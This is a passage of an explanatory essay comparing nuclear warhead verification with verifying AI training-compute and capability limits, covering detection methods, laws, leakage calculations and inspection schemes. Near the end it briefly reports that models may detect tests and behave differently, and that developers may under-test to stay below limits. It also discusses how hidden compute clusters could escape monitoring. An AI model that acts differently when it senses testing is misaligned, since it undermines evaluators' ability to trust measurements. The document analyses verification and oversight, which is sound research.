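The formula can be used to estimate which fakes would pass. If an item differed from the template only in a group with 10,000 counts, it would have to differ by about 436 counts, or 4.4 percent, to raise the average score to the limit of 30. But real warheads vary in composition and age. A harmless difference of 2 percent in a group with 100,000 counts would add 40 to the score, and the warhead would usually fail. Raising the limit to 60 would let most such warheads pass, but a fake could then differ by about 7 percent in the 10,000-count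 group and still pass about half the time.

TRIS includes this variation in its allowances, which leaves a similar gap. If counting errors are negligible, an item could differ from the template by almost twice the allowance in every group, including nearly 2 percent for uranium-235 and nearly 40 percent for americium-241, and still score below 4. An item that differed by about 7 percent in a group with a 1 percent allowance could also score below 4 if it matched perfectly everywhere else.

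Setting these limits well requires knowing how much a country's warheads vary, and only the host knows that. Tewell notes that researchers would need large numbers of like and unlike items to find out what tolerance is achievable. If a host asked for a wide allowance for americium, which builds up as plutonium ages, that would suggest that its pits differ in age or in how recently their plutonium was purified.

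Choosing energy groups involves the same trade-off. In a wide group, extra counts from one isotope can make up for missing counts from another, which helps a cheat. A narrow group around a single peak prevents this but records that isotope's signal more exactly. Stopping at a fixed total count also weakens the test, because the score then compares the shape of the spectrum and not its strength. A smaller piece of plutonium with a similar spectrum might pass, unless its weaker signal made the calibration source's share of the counts noticeably larger.

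### Gamma rays and an unknown foil

A physical mask lets the inspector see more detailed data. In nuclear resonance fluorescence, a nucleus absorbs gamma rays only at specific energies and then emits gamma rays. These energies differ between isotopes, so they can reveal a substitution that leaves the item's weight and shape unchanged. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016) proposed a method using this effect, which Vavrek and colleagues later tested at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

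An accelerator fires electrons at a metal target, which emits gamma rays over a wide range of energies. As the rays pass through the warhead, each isotope removes some of those at its own energies. The rest strike a foil that contains the same isotopes and makes it fluoresce. Lead shields the detectors from the warhead, so they record only the foil. In simplified form, the strength of an isotope's peak is

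R = k × e^(−μD) × (1 − e^(−νX)),

where D is the thickness of that isotope in the warhead, X is its thickness in the foil, and k, μ and ν are constants. The host keeps X secret. With invented constants of k = 1,000, μ = 0.5 per centimeter and ν = 1 per centimeter, a peak of about 239 could mean 1 centimeter in the warhead and 0.5 in the foil, or 1.5 in the warhead and 0.7 in the foil. The inspector cannot tell which. But if the same foil stays in place for the reference item and the declared item, a difference between the two items still changes the peak.

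The MIT team had no warheads, so it used 3.2 millimeters of depleted uranium between two layers of plastic that stood in for explosives. The fake had lead of the same weight per unit area instead of uranium. The team also made a thicker version with twice as much uranium. Each object took about an hour to measure.

| Object compared with its template | Difference in the uranium signal (standard deviations) |
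|---|---|
| Same object, measured the next day | 1.7 |
| All uranium replaced with lead, two runs | 7.9 and 9.8 |
| Thicker object, all uranium replaced | 10.7 |
| Thicker object, half the uranium replaced | 4.6 |

Vavrek and colleagues suggest failing an item at 3 standard deviations if catching fakes matters most, or at 5 if avoiding false alarms does. If the half-lead fake's true difference is 4.6 standard deviations, it would pass about 5 percent of the time with a limit of 3 and about two-thirds of the time with a limit of 5. Longer measurements would help, but they would not remove the changes in the beam between days that caused most of the genuine object's difference of 1.7.

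Real warheads are thicker, and the useful signals from uranium-235 and plutonium-239 are two to five times weaker than those from the uranium-238 in the test. For published warhead models, the team's figures imply its equipment would need about three weeks to detect lead in place of uranium in one design, and more than a year for the hardest plutonium design. A purpose-built facility with a beam 200 times stronger and ten times as many detectors could cut these times to 15–20 minutes and about 5 hours for each orientation. The team estimates the facility would cost about $5 million.

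### Slow neutrons and two time windows

Nuclei also absorb slow neutrons strongly at particular energies, which differ between isotopes. If a source releases neutrons in short pulses, the slower ones reach the detector later, so their arrival times reveal their energies. The energies at which few neutrons arrive show which isotopes the beam has passed through. The method suits bare pits, because the explosives around a pit can weaken the beam about a thousandfold.

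Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, tried the method with an encrypting filter. Their reference object was a cylinder of nine parts molybdenum to one part tungsten, with the two metals standing in for two plutonium isotopes. They detected cylinders with the wrong proportions in about five minutes per object. They also made a square block that matched the cylinder from the front because it had the same thickness of each metal along the beam. Rotating both objects by 45 or 90 degrees exposed the difference.

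The host must supply a new filter for each angle. If the host reused a filter, the inspector could divide the measurement at one angle by the measurement at another. The filter's effect would cancel out, and the ratio would reveal how the object's thickness changes with direction.

In an experiment reported in 2026, Kowitt and colleagues combined a mask with their analog circuit, which counts neutrons only in two agreed time windows. The first window, 54 to 58 microseconds after the pulse, covers neutrons of an energy that uranium-235 absorbs strongly. The second, 95 to 105 microseconds after the pulse, avoids the energies at which uranium-235 or uranium-238 absorbs strongly. It serves as a comparison, to guard against a fake that blocks neutrons of all energies. The operators divide the neutron rate in the first window by the rate in the second, and this ratio falls as the amount of uranium-235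 rises.

The reference object was a 0.7-millimeter foil of uranium with 91.7 percent uranium-235, and the fake was a 2-millimeter plate of depleted uranium. The mask was a sheet of 19.8 percent enriched uranium. In the longest run, the reference foil gave 2,321 counts in 4,424 seconds in the uranium-235 window and 3,713 counts in 2,645 seconds in the comparison window. The ratio of the two count rates was 0.374, compared with 0.482 for the fake. After adding two shorter runs with the reference foil, the team found a difference of 6 standard deviations between the foil and the fake.

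This result excludes data from one day when the neutron source was unstable. With a correction from a digital counter, those data give a difference of only about 3.6 standard deviations, so the fake would have passed a limit of 5. The parties would need to agree in advance on when to discard a run, or a host could blame the equipment for an unwelcome result. Replacing nearly all the uranium-235 is also the easiest substitution to detect. The team has not yet tested plutonium or fakes with the right materials in the wrong shape.

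### A neural network instead of a template

Kowitt and colleagues cite a related proposal from the China Institute of Atomic Energy, *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm Based on Interactive Zero Knowledge* (Lyu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025). It replaces the reference item with a neural network, a program that learns to classify examples, because inspectors cannot be sure a reference item is genuine and can use it only to check warheads of the same design.

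So far the scheme exists only in simulation. A neutron source triggers fissions in the warhead's uranium-235, and the resulting neutrons pass through a plastic wall with 400 holes to bubble detectors, which record them. The host has filled 60 percent of the holes with plastic rods in a secret random pattern. The wall scrambles what would otherwise be a recognizable image of a ball, but warheads with less uranium-235 still produce noticeably fewer neutrons.

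The researchers trained the network on simulated counts to output 1 if there is enough fissile material for a weapon and 0 if there is not. The genuine model contained 12 kilograms of uranium, 96.3 percent of it uranium-235. One fake had only 49 percent uranium-235, and another was missing 4 kilograms of the uranium. Lyu and colleagues report that the network distinguished real items from fakes, but they give no error rate.

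The researchers also wanted loose pieces of uranium with the same mass and enrichment as a warhead to pass, as evidence that the network does not depend on the secret design. This makes the scheme an attribute test, with a threshold that depends on which simulated items they labeled as genuine. Nobody has to publish the threshold, but anyone with the trained network could feed it simulated counts for 9, 10 and 11 kilograms and see where the answer changes. The simulations also start from data the host declares, so the training set could be sensitive if it described real designs.

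### What the inspector can still learn

TRIS is zero-knowledge as long as its information barrier works, and so is the punched-card system if the sheet covers every digit. The systems with physical masks rely less on electronics to keep secrets, but most show the inspector more than whether there is a match.

| System | What the inspector sees | Limit on the leak, according to its designers |
|---|---|---|
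| Gamma rays and foil | Full spectrum from the foil | An upper limit on each isotope, if the host adds extra plates |
| Neutrons and shaped mask (simulated) | Image and spectrum of pit and mask together | Upper limit on mass, and a wide range for plutonium-239 content |
| Neutrons and changing filters | Spectrum at each angle | More unknowns than measurements |
| Neutrons and analog circuit | Counts in two windows | No figure |
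| Neural network | Scrambled neutron counts and the answer | No figure |

The 2016 proposal was meant to check a warhead without revealing its structure or composition. Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge that their version is not zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees the foil's spectrum and not only whether the items match. The spectrum contains several uranium-238 peaks, each of which gives the inspector another equation, and with enough equations the inspector might be able to solve for both the warhead and the foil. The host could prevent this by putting plates of the same material, also of secret thickness, in the beam. An inspector who calculated a total thickness of 5 centimeters would then know only that the warhead contained no more than that. The team has not fully analyzed what the rest of the spectrum might reveal.

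The shaped mask comes from *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena*, which describes its method as zero-knowledge. The mask is thick where the pit is thin and thin where the pit is thick, so together they look like a flat plate. The inspector might learn that the pit contains less than 10 kilograms of plutonium, but the paper describes this information as useless because about 6 kilograms is enough for a critical mass.

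To hide the pit's isotopic composition, the host adds a plate of different plutonium. In the simulation, the pit and mask together were 5 centimeters thick and the plate was 2 centimeters thick. A pit with 93.5 percent plutonium-239 and a plate with 40.6 percent average (5 × 93.5 + 2 × 40.6) / 7, or 78.4 percent. A pit with 70.6 percent and a plate with 98 percent give the same average, so the inspector can tell only that the pit is between about 70 and 93 percent plutonium-239. That still tells the inspector something, but less than a pass at the usual isotopic ratio threshold of 0.1 would.

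Kowitt and colleagues show the inspector far less data but give no numerical limit for their foil. Since the foil can only add uranium-235 to the beam, the inspector could still use the counts to set an upper limit on the amount in the item. In the Chinese scheme, the inspector receives the detector counts as well as the answer, and the total count probably indicates how much uranium-235 is present.

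Sandia has concentrated on hiding an item's shape. In *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025) built an imager that records an item's fast-neutron emissions through an antisymmetric mask. It accepted a matching item and rejected a different one. Vavrek and colleagues had noted that an earlier version of the approach had not yet been shown to detect a substitute neutron source of similar shape and strength.

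The host has to decide how thick to make any mask that works by adding material. A thicker mask leaves the inspector with a looser upper limit but absorbs more of the beam. Plates that stopped half the rays would roughly double the measuring time. The MIT team left the extra plates out of its fluorescence experiment to keep the beam strong, so its one-hour measurements apply only to the less protected version.

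## Claims that an AI training run stayed below or passed a compute limit

Warhead inspectors want to know what an object contains, while AI regulators often want to know whether a model's training compute passed a public limit. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers usually keep this figure secret because rivals could use it to judge how efficiently they train. A truthful statement that a model stayed below the limit therefore confirms a claim but also narrows the range of a secret number, much as a green light on a warhead machine does.

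For language models, a common estimate of training compute is

C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) that are active for each token, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 450 billion active parameters and 27 trillion tokens takes about 7.3 × 10^25 operations. The formula covers pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Later stages add more, such as reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good answers.

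### The limits now in law

California's law SB 53 defines a "frontier" model as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations." The definition, as reprinted in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a developer cannot stay under the limit by splitting the training into stages.

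The European Union's limit is ten times lower. In October 2026, *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) still listed it as 10^25 and listed the California and New York limits as 10^26. The table also includes the other American laws and drafts described in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026), and a bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, circulated in Congress that autumn.

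| Rule | Limit (operations) | Effect or status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Law; presumes that the model poses systemic risk, which the developer can contest |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Law; strictest for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Law; amended in March 2026 to follow California's wording |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Law; same definition as California's |
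| Great American AI Act | 10^26 | Discussion draft in the House of Representatives |
| Anthropic's bill | 10^25 | Draft |

No treaty limits training compute.

### How governments chose the numbers

The 10^26 figure first appeared in an executive order by President Biden in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, finds no strong technical basis for it or for the European figure. Both were meant to single out a few very capable models that might cause serious harm, using compute as a convenient stand-in for capability.

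California's law requires officials to review its definitions every year, taking into account similar limits elsewhere and comments from industry, academics and others. They should prefer definitions that are simple to apply, that let a developer know before training whether the law will cover it, and that outsiders can verify. The law's list of considerations does not include what a true answer would reveal about the developer.

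That omission matters less here than it would for warheads. A host that agrees to a mass threshold reveals something about its pits. But a legislature sets one compute limit for everyone without knowing any developer's secret figure, so a developer reveals nothing just by being subject to the limit.

However, developers lobby over the limit, and their arguments can reveal roughly how much compute they use. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company had recommended a limit of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers since June. McCandlish expected this limit to bring more Claude models under regulation and to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. A reader could infer that some Claude models were probably trained with between 10^25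 and 10^26 FLOPs.

### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a record of how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He was responding to a similar disclosure by OpenAI the month before. The article also revealed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported, and that some of these models had advanced the frontier of capability. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high. McCandlish clarified that the total included reinforcement learning.

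McCandlish acknowledged that the disclosure was competitively harmful, but thought the issue had become too important for secrecy. A compute limit of 10^26 alone could miss capable models, and McCandlish said the limit had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation.

One can put a rough figure on the cost with the method used earlier for plutonium mass. As an invented starting point, suppose outsiders thought that a particular Claude model had used between 10^25.5 and 10^27 operations, and spread their belief evenly over the exponent. The range from 10^25.5 to 10^26 is a third of the total. A statement that this model stayed under 10^26 therefore gives

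log₂ (1.5 / 0.5) = log₂ 3 = 1.6 bits.

Kaplan wrote only of "most" models, which gives outsiders less information than a claim about all models would. If the statement raised outsiders' estimate of the chance that this model was under the limit from one-third to 80 percent, they gained about 0.66 bits.

Those bits are more valuable because the model's performance is public. A definite "under 10^26" would move the middle of the range from 10^26.25, or about 1.8 × 10^26, to 10^25.75, or about 5.6 × 10^25. Outsiders would conclude that Anthropic had reached a known level of performance with about a third of the compute they had assumed. A rival that had spent 3 × 10^26 operations on an equally good model would learn that it had used more than three times as much as Anthropic. It would know that a better method existed, though not what it was, and might put more people to work on finding it.

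Outsiders began such calculations within a day. backslashN (2026) raised the statement on the online forum LessWrong, in *backslashN's Shortform*. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, then revised an earlier guess about the models in the Claude Opus 4 series. Nesov had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, which gives 3 × 10^26 operations. The new guess was 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7.3 × 10^25. Nesov also halved the estimated size of the training cluster, from the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 25,000.

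Those figures may be wrong, since Kaplan did not say which models were under the limit. But Nesov combined Kaplan's statement with the prices customers pay to use the models and with assumptions about Anthropic's profit margins. When combined with such information, one answer about compute can also shift estimates of a model's size and the hardware behind it, which a leakage calculation that looked only at compute would miss.

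### Why a fixed limit ages

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with fewer operations. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, and gave each model a single capability score, S. They then assumed that

S = k × ln(F) + b,

where F is training compute, k is how much the score rises with compute, and b is the quality of the training method. To find k, they used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models within each family differ in compute but share the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of

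e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year from now and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. The threefold correction in the invented example above amounts to roughly eight months of progress.

The estimate is very uncertain. Depending on the model family used to find k, plausible estimates range from no improvement to a factor of 50 a year. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 family, which gave the highest figures, but had no strong reason to exclude it. They also assumed that methods improve equally fast at every scale, because they lacked the data to test this. The table shows what several of their estimates would mean for a limit of 10^26.

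| Source of estimate | Yearly gain | Equivalent of 10^26 a year later | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 family only | 4× | 2.5 × 10^25 | 20 months |
| All three families | 6× | 1.7 × 10^25 | 15 months |
| All three families, counting the most efficient models | 9× | 1.1 × 10^25 | 13 months |
| LLaMA 3.1 family only | 20× | 5 × 10^24 | 9 months |

Compute limits would have become outdated more slowly in the past. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the compute needed to match a well-known image-recognition program fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. It halved every 16 months, so a tenfold fall would have taken about four and a half years.

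On the central estimate, lowering the limit from 10^26 to 10^25, as Anthropic recommends, would make up for about 15 months of progress. The lower limit would also cover more developers. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that Anthropic's bill would eventually cover much smaller companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

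Leaving the limit at 10^26 avoids that problem only briefly, because developers are also using more compute. Grok 3 became the first model to pass 10^26 in February 2025. The Center for Data Innovation cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed that level by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The limit can thus cover more and more models that are no longer exceptional, while missing exceptional models that were trained efficiently. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the latest models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek fell outside California's definition, although American government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

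A developer can also stay under the limit by distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model gains much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but the 2026 amendments removed that provision. A distilled model is the closest equivalent to a plutonium item that passes a mass test without being a pit, except that the developer has broken no rule.

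Plutonium thresholds do not age like this, because a given pit design needs the same amount of plutonium every year. How much an answer about a compute limit reveals also changes over time. In 2023 every developer could have answered "below 10^26," and outsiders would have learned nothing, as with the 500-gram threshold at Los Alamos. Three years later, the same answer came as a surprise. If governments keep a limit useful by moving it closer to the amount of compute leading developers use, each answer will therefore tend to reveal more.

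The European Commission can change its limit without new legislation, whereas California's officials can only recommend a change. If a developer answers publicly under both laws, an outsider can learn more from the two answers than from one. For example, an outsider whose belief was spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10^24 to 10^27 would gain 1.6 bits from learning that a model lay between 10^25 and 10^26, but only 0.6 bits from learning that it lay below 10^26.

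### Proving a claim without showing the run

Anthropic simply announced its figure, which might not satisfy a regulator or a rival government. A crude check would multiply the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, but in practice might average 40 percent of that. At this rate, 25,000 H100s perform 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 in about 116 days.

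An inspector who knew only the number of chips and the dates of the run would have to allow for the chips having run at full speed. Suppose the run used 7 × 10^25 operations over 81 days. At full speed, the same chips could have performed 1.75 × 10^26 operations in that time, so an honest developer could not prove that it had stayed below 10^26. The developer would also have disclosed the size of its cluster and the length of its run, which may be more sensitive than whether it stayed below the limit.

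Existing cryptographic tools suggest a more discreet procedure:

1. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the data and settings used between them. It gives the inspector a hash of each record, as in the punched-card system.
2. After training, the inspector picks some of the intervals at random.
3. Computers that both sides trust rerun those intervals out of the inspector's sight. They check that each one leads from one saved copy to the next and takes the declared number of operations.
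4. The computers add up the declared operations for the whole run and display only "below" or "above."

If the developer had falsified a tenth of the intervals, 30 random checks would catch it about 96 percent of the time. The computers would need certification and authentication, like any information barrier. The rerun would also need some tolerance, since the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips.

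The law or treaty sets the limit in this procedure. The computers could compare the total with 10^25 as easily as with 3 × 10^26. Better cryptography would not reduce the 1.6 bits in the earlier example, because those bits come from the answer itself.

It is easier to prove that a run passed a limit than that it stayed below. Valid records of 1.2 × 10^26 operations can prove the first claim even if other records are missing. To confirm the second, the inspector also needs to know that no computation has been left out. If the first saved copy of the model holds random numbers, the developer did not start from a partly trained model. But the training data might still have come from a larger model, and the rerun would not show how much compute was used to train that model.

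The parties also need to agree on which operations to count. In an invented example, pretraining takes 7 × 10^25 operations, reinforcement learning takes 2 × 10^25, and an older model uses another 2 × 10^25 to write some of the training text. The total is 9 × 10^25 without the older model's operations and 1.1 × 10^26 with them, and California's definition does not mention operations of that kind. The definition also treats all operations alike, although the same hardware can perform more 8-bit operations per second than 16-bit ones. The ratio is about 2 on older Nvidia chips, and Nesov puts it at 4.4 on Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. A developer close to the limit could pass or fail depending on these choices, even if every operation were counted correctly.

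### Inspectors who may see the secrets

A developer can also let a trusted outsider look at its records. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to place evaluators from several organizations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. They would monitor measures including how the company divides up its compute, and with that much access they could presumably check a training run's total compute too. In November 2026 California officials recommended making independent testing and verification mandatory through all stages of training (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

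In this arrangement the evaluator takes the place of the information barrier, and the public has to trust what the evaluator is allowed to report, which may include little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined a different question, how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR, which evaluates AI models and their risks, could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that might help other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose whether anything was missing and whether its findings depended on the missing material, but it found some deletions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

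A yes-or-no answer about compute would be much easier to publish than METR's evidence. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluator is honest and independent, because they cannot check this by random sampling, as an inspector can with saved records. The approach also suits companies better than rival states. A company can hold an evaluator to a contract, but China would be very unlikely to give American inspectors free access to its most advanced training runs in return for a promise of confidentiality.

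### Undeclared runs and the comparison with warheads

Between states, the larger danger is an undeclared run. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally record a hash of the model they are working on. Inspectors could then examine a random sample of chips and require the owner to match each hash with a declared run. If a hidden run used 1 percent of the chips and each of those chips had recorded it, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. The method works only if inspectors know where all the chips are.

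Small clusters would probably escape monitoring, so a treaty would need a second threshold for how much hardware a state may leave unmonitored. This threshold would have to fall as training methods improve. A hidden cluster of 2,500 H100s, again at 40 percent of full speed, would need more than three years to perform 10^26 operations. If, a year later, a dangerous capability required only 1.7 × 10^25 operations, the same cluster could reach it in a little over six months.

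This is why backslashN saw Kaplan's statement as bad news for proposed agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One of them, Plan A, would publish advances in training methods on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If leading models need less compute than Plan A's designers thought, smaller clusters matter sooner. Another LessWrong user concluded that a pause under Plan A could not last as long. Nesov was less sure, because the most dangerous capabilities might still require more than 10^26 operations, and because Kaplan said "most", so the strongest Claude models may have used more.

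Mauricio Baker compared the two fields in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Baker expects inspectors in both to face well-resourced adversaries, protect sensitive information and track items that also have peaceful uses, such as chips in AI's case, across a whole country. Baker sees the main difference as political. States gave AI security a fairly low priority at the time and were less likely to accept costly inspections, though that could change as the risks became more pressing.

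*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is more skeptical. It argues that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that there is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI in advance. Methods for examining the inside of a neural network cannot yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

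This objection is stronger for claims about what a model can do than for claims about compute. Chips are physical objects that draw power and give off heat, and inspectors can count them. But compute is a much less direct sign of danger than plutonium. A plutonium bomb requires plutonium, whereas a developer with better methods can build the same model with a sixth of the operations. Evidence of compute also does not last as long. A pit still contains its plutonium years later, so inspectors can measure it again. After a training run, they have only the finished model and whatever records the developer kept, and the model alone does not show how many operations went into it.

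## Claims that an AI model is above or below a capability limit

Compute is only a stand-in for what a model can do, so several developers also set limits on dangerous abilities. They publish these limits in safety frameworks, in which a company names certain abilities in advance and promises precautions if one of its models acquires them.

### Limits written in words

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, gives a typical example of a capability limit: the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Evaluators can ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and compare the groups' success rates. The limit doesn't include a number for how much help is too much, and measuring the help takes many people.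 If 10 percent of novices succeed unaided and 20 percent succeed with the model, evaluators would need about 200 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result.

In February, Anthropic (2026) released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. One of its limits concerned AI that could speed up AI research enough to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year." After readers asked for clarification, Anthropic acknowledged that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. If research also depends on scarce chips, doubling productivity might speed up progress by only 40 percent, so a model could be over the limit on the second reading but well under it on the first.

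Anthropic clarified the definition in version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and had reached version 3.4 (2026) by July. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated limits for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A host and an inspector would find it very hard to renegotiate a plutonium threshold that often.

Anthropic's staff decide whether a model has crossed a capability limit by weighing several kinds of evidence, not by a single test, and publish their conclusion in a risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines part of the February 2026 report, which relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of research skill and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR saw a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions, which gave it far more information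 than other readers had.

### Two announcements and what rivals learned

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organizations so that they could find flaws in their own software.

Rivals could learn something from the restriction alone. The parties to a warhead inspection can keep a red light secret, but a developer that has promised visible precautions above a limit must reveal that a model has crossed it or break the promise. A normal release likewise reveals that the developer judged the model to be below the limit. If a rival had thought there was a one-in-five chance that existing methods could produce such a hacking model by that spring, the announcement gave it log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information and showed which skill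 was worth pursuing.

The announcement did not reveal how Anthropic had trained the model. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but found its practical gain in discovering them unclear.

Such an announcement is also good advertising, so a developer might exaggerate. The organizations in Project Glasswing could partly check the claim because they could try the model themselves. In October, Anthropic (2026) reported that these organizations had found many vulnerabilities, but conceded that this had not yet reduced the risk of cyberattacks enough.

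Outsiders could not check the second announcement in the same way. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They saw no immediate threat to the public and no effect on the post-quantum standards, which are newer encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers.

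A rival still learned that the weaknesses exist and that current models can find them. If it had thought this 5 percent likely, it gained log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, of information. The success of two separate teams suggests that a third could also succeed, and the exemption for post-quantum standards narrows the search. A rival would have learned more from exact dates, because it could have matched them to known models and estimated how capable a model has to be to find them.

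The public struggled to judge how serious the problem was. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the companies named no algorithm. On December 2, three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, but a separate notice from one of them, the National Security Agency, described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information." Bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to almost $44,700 and soon fell back, although the companies had not revealed whether the weaknesses affected the mathematics behind its signatures. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets.

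Cryptography is unusual because a developer can sometimes prove an ability without showing the method. An outsider could publish a new public key, and the developer could forge a signature that verifies with that key. But the forgery would reveal which algorithm was weak, and this test would work only if the attack were already practical.

The announcement also usefully gave defenders a reason to act, which a green light on a warhead machine does not do. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves now plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027 instead of several years later.

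### A measurement without a unit

A plutonium test compares two masses in grams, but AI capability has no such unit. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that every existing scale measures something related to capability but not capability itself. Points on an AI scale also lack the fixed size of a degree of temperature, so one more point can mean a large improvement or a small one.

One attempt at a common scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which builds on the method of Ho and colleagues. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that it combines many tests by item response theory, a statistical method that places models and tests on the same scale. In a simple version, a model's expected score on a test is

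P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − d))),

where C is the model's capability, d is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. With a set to 1, a model exactly at the test's difficulty scores 50 percent, and one that is a point stronger scores 73 percent. A model four points above the difficulty scores 98.2 percent and one five points above it scores 99.3 percent, a gap that a few faulty questions could hide. Tests therefore wear out as models improve. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

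The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, a score of 154.0, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If the limit were 155, nobody could tell with confidence from this score whether the model was above or below it.

The builders of AVNG could check their machine with plutonium of certified mass, but no institute can certify a model's capability. The closest substitute is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Both sides could run the test on identical copies and check that it gives the expected score. But the best open models are less capable than the best closed ones, so both sides could check the test only at capability levels well below a limit meant for the strongest models.

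Scores also depend on effort and tools. Kaplan's December post charted scores on Anthropic's own version of the index. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal setup and OpenAI's models only in their public setup.

The result also depends on the number of attempts. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 200 tries on average. Evaluators who try 100 times have a 61 percent chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

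As with compute, it is much easier to prove that a model is above a limit than that it is below, because a single success can show that the model has an ability, while a failure may only mean that the evaluators didn't try hard enough. A developer that wants its model to be rated below a limit also has a reason to test it half-heartedly, whereas a warhead host has to put real plutonium in the container to pass a mass test.

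Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's August risk report lists this as a limitation because test awareness may be more common than the company believes. Of four recent Claude models that Anthropic compared, Fable 5.2, the strongest, scored highest on test awareness. AVNG's designers had a similar worry about their measuring equipment, so they gave it no information about whether an item was secret. Hiding a test from a model is harder because the questions themselves are clues.

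### Testing a model in a sealed computer

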